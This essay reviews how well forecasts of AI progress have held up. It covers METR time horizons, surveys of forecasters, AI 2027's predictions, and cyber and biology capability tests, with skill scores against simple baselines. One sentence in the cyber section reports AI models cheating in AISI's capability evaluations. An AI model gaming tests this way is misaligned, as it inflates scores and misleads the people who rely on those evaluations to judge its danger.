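Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best models from any developer with two companies' internal results. It doesn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those use matched models.

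The remaining objection is that some tasks employees hand over may be impossible, for instance because a necessary file is missing. Even a modest share of such tasks would make the measured 80% horizon much shorter. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible, and that on the others a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's S-shaped curve, the 94% horizon is one twenty-fifth of the 50% horizon, so the impossible tasks reduce the measured 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. They shorten the measured 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon.

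OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Its agents had a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably around two or three hours. That is at least ten times the 12 minutes that Naam gives for the 80% horizon. This evidence is only suggestive, because a mixture of easy and very hard tasks of the same length could produce the same pattern.

The two kinds of horizon also probably measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same code. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, a two-hour task on METR's scale could be 7 to 24 minutes on OpenAI's. Combined with the fivefold effect of impossible tasks in the example, this would make the internal horizon 25 to 90 times shorter, enough to account for the ratios of 33 and 41. Nobody has published the data needed to check either effect.

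Naam's criticism is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much ordinary research an AI can take over, but weak evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference in how companies count human time, would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Growth could also look slower if employees handed over harder work as the models improved, but four months of data is too little to tell whether they did.

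The starting level a forecaster should use depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer system is often like a benchmark task, since the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked and may be able to try again. Average success rates can understate that danger. METR reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so an attacker could repeatedly use the model for the kinds of work it always gets right. Running a research program is more like the work inside OpenAI, with vague goals and mistakes that may go unnoticed for weeks. Choosing the wrong measure could distort a forecast far more than an ordinary measurement error would, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

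## The record of forecasts of general AI progress

Enough forecasts of AI progress have now come due to show how large the errors are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores one of the older sets. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast events in AI, climate and other fields, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Some participants were specialists in the field they were forecasting, and others were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events.

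Three more sets of forecasts date from around the start of 2025. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. At about the same time, 421 volunteers, mostly with a few years' experience in AI, predicted results for the end of 2025 in another survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes their predictions. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared its 2025 part with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

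The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's early results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts and several others with what happened. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

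| Forecaster | Issued | Lead time | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | About 3 years | Chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2 years | AI solves a major open math problem around 2054 | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 | About 28 years too late |
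| Survey of 421 | Around the start of 2025 | 1 year | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | Too low by 0.7 points |
| Survey of 421 | Same | 1 year | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | Too low by 13 points |
| Survey of 421 | Same | 1 year | SWE-bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | Too high by 7 points |
| Survey of 421 | Same | 1 year | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
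| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 3 to 4 months | SWE-bench Verified: 85% | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 17 months | Revenue of the largest AI company: $38 billion a year | About $65 billion | Too low by about 40% |
| Todd | August 2025 or soon after | Up to 16 months | FrontierMath at the end of 2026: 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low by at least 62 points |
| Most of the standing panel | August 2025 or later | Up to 16 months | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026: 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 | At least 8 months too late |
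| Cotra | January 2026 | 11 months | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026: 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too low by a factor of at least 1.7 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with checkable answers, and OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks. Nine of the eleven rows show underestimates. Both overestimates are for SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems.

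The last row shows how fast a forecast can go out of date. When Cotra made it, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The old trend would have given slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which, counted in doublings, was already more than half the progress expected for the year. In March Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

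*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the March guess. Neither comparison is exact, because METR had changed its tasks by then and most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

### Scores against simple baselines

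The survey of 421 people is the easiest to score, because Epoch AI lists the results that participants could see when they answered. The median answer had a skill score, relative to a forecast of no change, of 0.96 on FrontierMath, 0.74 on OSWorld, 0.44 on revenue and 0.23 on SWE-bench Verified.

The low SWE-bench figure depends on the starting point. OpenAI had just announced o3, which raised the record from 55% to 71.7%. Measured from the earlier record, the same forecast would have a skill of 0.73. *AI 2027* had a far lower skill on SWE-bench, −3.2, despite its much shorter lead time. The record rose only from 72% to 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5.

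Few of these forecasts were clearly more accurate than extrapolating the old trend. Many survey participants said they expected AI companies' revenue to keep growing two- or threefold a year. The three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and 2.5 times that is $16 billion, the median forecast. The median forecast was therefore no more accurate than extrapolating the trend, and both were too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

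Cotra did better. If the horizon at the end of 2026 were 40 hours, the January forecast would have a skill of about 0.75 relative to a forecast of no change and 0.26 relative to the old trend, with errors measured in doublings. If the horizon were 80 hours, the skill would be 0.57 and 0.13, respectively.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the typical participant in the 2022 tournament did not outperform an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. But these results cover all 38 questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where simple algorithms are hard to beat. They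 don't show how participants would have compared with the trend algorithm on the AI questions alone.

### METR's shrinking doubling time

The most widely used trend has changed a lot in under two years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and estimated that it had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues puts it at roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal.

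The table compares later measurements with a forecast that extends the 7-month doubling time from March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about one hour. It also includes a faster trend, with a doubling time of 4.7 months (143 days), which METR's researchers found when they fitted only the models from 2024.

| Time after March 2025 | Measured horizon | 7-month trend | Its skill against no change | 4.7-month trend | Its skill against the 7-month trend |
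|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (GPT-5) | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.60 | 2.1 hours | 0.73 |
| 8 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 0.50 | 3.3 hours | 0.50 |
| 11 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | About 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.44 | 5.1 hours | 0.38 |
| 20 months (GPT-6 Astra and others) | About 40 hours | 7.2 hours | 0.54 | 19 hours | 0.57 |

The 7-month trend was too low by half a doubling after 5 months and by 2.5 doublings after 20 months, when the measured horizon was more than five times the forecast. Its skill relative to a forecast of no change stayed near one half throughout. A trend that grows at half the true rate always predicts half the true number of doublings, so its error grows in proportion to the error of the no-change forecast.

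Not all of the fall from 7 months to 3.6 reflects faster progress after March 2025. On METR's original test, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Leaving out the slower years before 2023 therefore accounts for about 48 days of the fall to 131 days, and METR's revised tasks account for the other 34. There were already signs of a faster pace before that revision. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

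A forecaster in March 2025 still had good reasons to distrust the faster trend. It rested on a handful of models, and a plain exponential fit METR's data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a curve on which growth keeps accelerating. Fithian later found another reason, which is that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so growth in those years probably looked faster than it was, and one might have expected it to slow afterward. Instead, the horizon grew faster on longer tasks, which makes a real acceleration more likely.

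### Bias and loss of skill

Forecasts that err consistently in one direction are biased, but they can still contain useful information, and anyone who knows the size of the bias can correct for it. Loss of skill is worse, because the forecasts are then no more informative than the baseline and no simple correction helps.

The errors of the 7-month trend were almost entirely bias. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have been within about half a doubling of the measured horizon on all four dates in the table. But METR published that figure in November 2026, partly on the basis of the same models, so forecasters could not have used it in 2025.

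*AI 2027* had the opposite bias. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months ahead takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The delay grows in proportion to the lead time, so a scenario that looks nearly right after a few months can be more than a year late on developments it placed two years ahead.

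The predictions behind the single percentage varied widely in how closely they matched events. SWE-bench scores fell well short of the prediction, while OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a pace of 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse measure.

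The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is judged. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the intended curve, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published one, which contained an error. A commenter quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) saw that the published graph put the horizon at four hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the scenario. By Todd's account, models reached three hours the following April, so the graph was ahead of actual progress by months rather than years.

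Other comparisons have very different results. Mowshowitz thinks, based on METR's findings on the pace of research at Anthropic, that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are 111 times what OpenAI's models manage in the company's own research and 114 times the figure at Google.

The scenario's purpose also explains part of the overestimate. According to Todd, it described the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median. When possible dates stretch far into the future, the single most likely date usually comes before the median, the date with even odds on either side. A reader who treated the scenario as a central forecast would expect events too soon, even if the authors' probabilities were sound.

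Correcting a known bias is hard because the bias changes over time. Someone who slowed *AI 2027*'s forecast to 65% of its pace in February would have been predicting progress that was too slow by July. Company leaders have also been too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen in 6 to 18 months. That rule would have been useful, but it gives a wide range, with an upper end three times its lower end.

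### Why most forecasts were too low

Todd's main explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the change would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This hedge was reasonable at the time, but it meant the forecasts would all miss in the same direction whichever trend continued. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so they were all too low.

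Another mistake was to think in percentage points. Todd argues that when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but many people would expect a score of 10% to rise next to only 12%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so whether an error counts as large depends partly on the scale.

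The worst misses were in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, in about 2054. Karger and colleagues found that the median expert on the standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

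Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The size of this error depends on how it is measured. A median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late, but if the probability is spread evenly over the years, it also implied a roughly 5% chance that AI would succeed by the end of 2026. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 works out to about 6% a year. Events this unlikely do happen, so one of them is weak evidence that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

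Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress but were far too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology is a poor explanation for their AI forecasts. In 2024, devices that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both areas. On average, they gave a 24.6% probability to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and the Olympiad, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Their higher expectations made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on carbon capture, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

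Forecasters' knowledge seems to have mattered more to their accuracy than how far ahead they looked. At the start of 2025, the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% by the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. Todd forecast 32% for a year later, despite having several more months of evidence. The survey's participants followed AI closely, mostly expected rapid progress, and had recently seen o3's score jump to 24%. But participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected it later.

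The trend break is the best-supported explanation for the forecasting errors of 2025 and 2026. It also means that many of the underestimates came from the same failure to foresee the spread of reasoning models, so the long list of them contains few independent mistakes.

### Which forecasts get scored

Some of the apparent bias comes from the order in which questions are settled. If someone predicts that AI will solve a famous problem in 2054, early success can prove the forecast too late within two years. If AI instead took until 2090, nobody would know before 2054 that the forecast was too early. When only a few years have passed, open-ended questions can therefore produce many proven underestimates of progress and hardly any proven overestimates. Todd's check in October 2026 of forecasts for the end of that year had a milder version of the same problem, since models could already have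 passed a predicted score, but any still below it had time left to reach it.

Questions with a fixed date avoid this, as long as someone scores all of them on that date. The survey of 421 people is the best example. Some of its forecasts were too high and others too low, both on the benchmarks in the table and on other questions. Participants underestimated revenue, but they expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. Forecasters do tend to underestimate AI, but the record as a whole probably exaggerates this tendency.

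Forecasters also tend to ask about things that are easy to score. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. The acceleration did not appear on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools, although there was too little data to rule it out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capability index. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Forecasts about everyday work might underestimate progress much less.

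When models approach a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark can also no longer measure how far they have exceeded a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so the measured error for the most extreme underestimates is only a minimum. The standing panel's forecasts for 2030 may be overtaken too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by that year. Todd reports that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The question may in practice be settled years before 2030, in which case it will be a poor test of skill at forecasting five years ahead.

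### No skill horizon yet

Researchers can't determine a skill horizon from this record because the forecasts come from different groups and concern different tests. To do so, they would need forecasts of the same quantity by the same people at many different leads, with enough cases at each lead to average out luck. Skill relative to a forecast of no change ranges from −3.2 at three to four months to 0.96 at one year, but this difference reflects the choice of test much more than the lead.

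The time horizon comes closest to a consistent series. The 4.7-month trend beat the 7-month one at all four dates, with no sign of its advantage ending by 20 months. However, choosing that trend to score involves hindsight, and all four comparisons start from the same model and cover a single stretch of history. The measurements are also uncertain. The faster trend's skill against the slower one at 11 months would be 0.92 at the low end of METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.17 at the high end.

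The skill horizon, measured against the old trend, could be under a year for a typical forecaster, as the revenue forecasts suggest, or well over 20 months for someone who recognizes early that the pace has changed. The only evidence at three years is the 2022 tournament, where the crowd did not beat the trend, but only part of the test was about AI. There are no scored results for longer leads. Accuracy at short leads is also a poor guide to whom to trust at long ones, because in the tournament it had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw from AI and other threats by 2100.

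Better data are coming. The standing panel answers questions every month and sometimes returns to old subjects. In April and May 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed it again about when rapid progress might come. Repeated forecasts of one outcome would show directly how error shrinks as the date approaches. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, when researchers will first be able to score these forecasters on predictions made about eight years ahead.

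## The record for cyber, biological and AI-research capabilities

Only a handful of public forecasts about dangerous capabilities have resolved. Their errors range from a few months to about five years, and how far ahead the forecasts were made explains little of the variation.

### A backtested forecast of hacking scores

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how AI agents would score on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, and on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. They started from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They extended a straight line through the ratings of the record-setting models, then used an S-curve to convert ratings into test scores:

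rating = c × (release date) + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

They chose this method after backtesting six methods on 38 older models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the record scores in the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

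| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Common factor in benchmark scores | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method was typically off by about 8 percentage points. Pimpale and colleagues used the second most accurate method because it relies on Arena ratings, which nearly every frontier model has, while many models lack the benchmark scores that the best method requires. The ranking of the methods could easily be due to luck, since few models set records. The backtest covered general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not hacking, and some of its forecasts were for only about two months ahead.

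They forecast that the best available set-up would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast, made about 11 months ahead, was 6 points too high. The median forecast of the 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025 was almost as accurate, at 88%. The error of the 87% forecast was about a third smaller than the error from assuming no change from o3's 71.7% (a skill score of 0.34).

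The method underestimated how fast Cybench scores would rise. It forecast a score of 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 for reaching 90%. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which essentially reached the test's maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The forecast S-curve implies a score of about 75% for that month. AI therefore took at most 14 months to reach 90%, compared with the 22 months forecast.

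Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the extra compute reasoning models use when answering. That could explain why the Cybench forecast was too low, but not why the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Both forecasts used the same trend line for Arena ratings, so a mistake about general progress should have pushed them in the same direction. The opposite errors suggest that the weaker step was converting general ability into a score on a particular test, although Mythos Preview arrived three months after the date used for SWE-bench.

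Their forecasts for a simple scaffold were lower, with models reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028 instead of March 2026. Scoring those forecasts requires running newer models in the same simple scaffold.

Their third test, RE-Bench, measures machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1 matches human experts. They forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and 1 for around December 2026, but the 95% interval for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval is so wide that hardly any outcome could prove it wrong, though it probably reflects their real uncertainty.

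### How far ahead of trend Mythos was

To break into a system through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Someone extending the line would have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits in about November 2026.

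This error is close to the eight-month error on Cybench, but it is hardly independent evidence, because Cybench is part of the index and the same model caused both surprises.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doubts that Mythos broke the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. On that view, the break was that developers could make models bigger again. A forecast conditional on model size might then have been right, while a forecast by calendar date failed because outsiders didn't know a much larger model was coming.

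It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also a leap in finding flaws, because benchmarks for that ability were either saturated or nonexistent. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations had disclosed, and found the number 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched. Scoring forecasts of flaw-finding ability will require a better measure of it.

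### A doubling time that kept shrinking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applies the time-horizon method to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

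The two estimates are hard to tell apart over short periods. In the five months after November 2025, a doubling time of 8 months would have raised the horizon by a factor of 1.5, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would have raised it by a factor of 2.1. After two years, the factors would be 8 and 34.

AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction, but planners may well use it as one. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could do 16-minute hacking tasks with 80% reliability. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, or 39 months on the first trend (one doubling about every 8 months) and 23 months on the second (about every 4.7 months). About seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt.

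Six tasks are too few to prove that the model's horizon had passed eight hours. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the 8-month trend.

AISI checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate from three months earlier was far outside that range, and so apparently was the progress that followed. This check can show whether one odd result is driving the trend, but not whether the trend is about to change.

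*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) had already found a faster doubling time in June 2025, about 5 months, using five benchmarks. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. As with METR's software horizon, the choice of years accounts for much of the difference.

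The estimated levels differ much more than the rates. Peters put the best models of June 2025 at 6 minutes with 50% reliability, while Lyptus put early-2026 models at about three hours. That increase would require almost five doublings in well under a year. Much of the gap probably comes from the tests, since Peters gave models a single attempt and Lyptus allowed them two million tokens per task.

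AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Newer models benefit more from larger token limits, so this limit probably makes progress look slower than it is. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate scores where reviewers miss it.

### Biologists and a virology test

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would reach various biological capabilities. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in virology experiments. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median forecast was after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched that team by April 2025, according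 to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The forecast was therefore too late by about five years or more, even though the event happened within four months of the forecast. Such a large error over such a short period suggests that participants were badly wrong about what existing models could do. OpenAI had already announced o3 when the survey began, so some participants may have been forecasting an ability that an unreleased model already had.

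The 421 people surveyed at about the same time forecast benchmark scores much better, probably because they followed AI closely and could see the current scores. The biologists were experts on the danger but not necessarily on the models. Running the test before asking the biologists to forecast its result would probably have prevented most of their error.

Among the same participants, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. If those estimates were right, the current risk was five times what the experts thought, because they didn't realize AI had already reached that level.

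### What the score meant in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a direct test of whether AI helped beginners do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The trial began in June 2025, two months after o3's virology result. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

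Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI had outperformed experts at answering questions about laboratory problems, but it did not measurably help beginners finish all three tasks.

With so few successes, however, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. Among AI users, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. AI users also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks after the trial gave a best estimate of a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A fivefold improvement is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with a doubling.

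The models were weakest where the work required exact details. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Epoch AI had argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that even benchmarks designed around practical skills leave out much of the complexity of real laboratory work.

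Experts were also wrong about the trial, but in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were announced.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
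| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was 22 points too high. If forecasters had assumed that AI made no difference and reused their 12% forecast for the internet group, they would have missed by 7 points. Against that baseline, their forecast had a skill of about −2.2. The lead time was practically zero, because the trial was already under way or finished when they answered.

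Virologists did worst, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own routine work is for beginners. The groups were small, though, so the ranking is uncertain. Parry and colleagues also found that people hardly changed their estimates of the danger after learning the results. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 went from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That 0.3% is the same as the baseline in the earlier survey, although by the time of the later survey AI had met the condition that was expected to raise it to 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. Still, the match suggests that experts give a test result more weight when they imagine it than after it has happened.

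After seeing the results, most participants expected little improvement. Their median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since the trial tested only models from mid-2025.

### Forecasts of threshold dates

When a model will cross a company's danger threshold is harder to forecast than a test score or a trial result, because someone has to judge when it has done so. A forecast posted online in the second half of 2025 gave a median date of late 2025 for AI that could help novices acquire and use known biological weapons, and late 2026 for AI that could help experts develop novel ones. These abilities correspond roughly to Anthropic's lower and higher biology thresholds.

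Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. That fits the forecast of late 2025 but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic had already announced in May 2025 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the equivalent threshold. The threshold could therefore have been crossed at any time in those 16 months, so we couldn't detect a forecast error of half a year in either direction.

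In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. The forecast of late 2026 therefore looks slightly too early. A single miss is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because half of a calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass before the event happens.

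The forecaster chose that date by assuming that AI could help experts once it could reliably do tasks that take a person eight hours. Extrapolating METR's time horizons suggested that AI would do such tasks with 80% reliability by about December 2026. By November 2026, the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% reliability. METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons implies roughly 7 to 10 hours at 80%, so the extrapolation was nearly right. The assumption linking software tasks to weapons research was the weak part of the forecast, at least by Anthropic's judgment.

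Anthropic also changed its higher threshold. In 2025 it concerned substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. By 2026 it concerned replacing one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would need. A forecaster could have predicted models' capabilities correctly and still have been wrong about whether they would cross the threshold.

### What a large revision reveals

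The most ambitious forecasts about AI research are still unresolved, but their revisions are somewhat informative. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year, including for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

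In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident." Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

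On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected this AI to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR's assessment of Anthropic had changed their minds. The yearly gain on Anthropic's capability index had risen from about 15 points to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of

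1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The 80% is METR's guess. If AI's share were 50%, the most that Tadepalli's argument allows, the factor would be about 1.45.

The Brier score can be used to interpret the size of such a revision. A forecaster who changes an event's probability from p to q should now expect the old forecast to score worse than the new one by (p − q)². Suppose Kokotajlo's probability for before 2029 rose from 50% in August to 80% in November. He should then expect the August forecast to score 0.25 and the November one 0.16, which makes the old forecast 0.09 worse.

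The August forecast could still have been careful, because new evidence moves even a perfect forecaster's probability, which must end at 0 or 1. Starting from 50%, the squared revisions until the end of 2028 should add up to 0.25 on average. A jump to 80% would use up 36% of that total in about 10% of the time. If evidence arrived evenly, a typical revision over those twelve weeks would be about 16 points, so a revision of 30 points would be unusual but not extraordinary.

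All three of the project's updates in 2026 moved toward earlier dates. A calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise the forecast now. Repeated revisions in the same direction can therefore indicate bias, but three updates are only weak evidence, since three fair coin tosses come out the same a quarter of the time.

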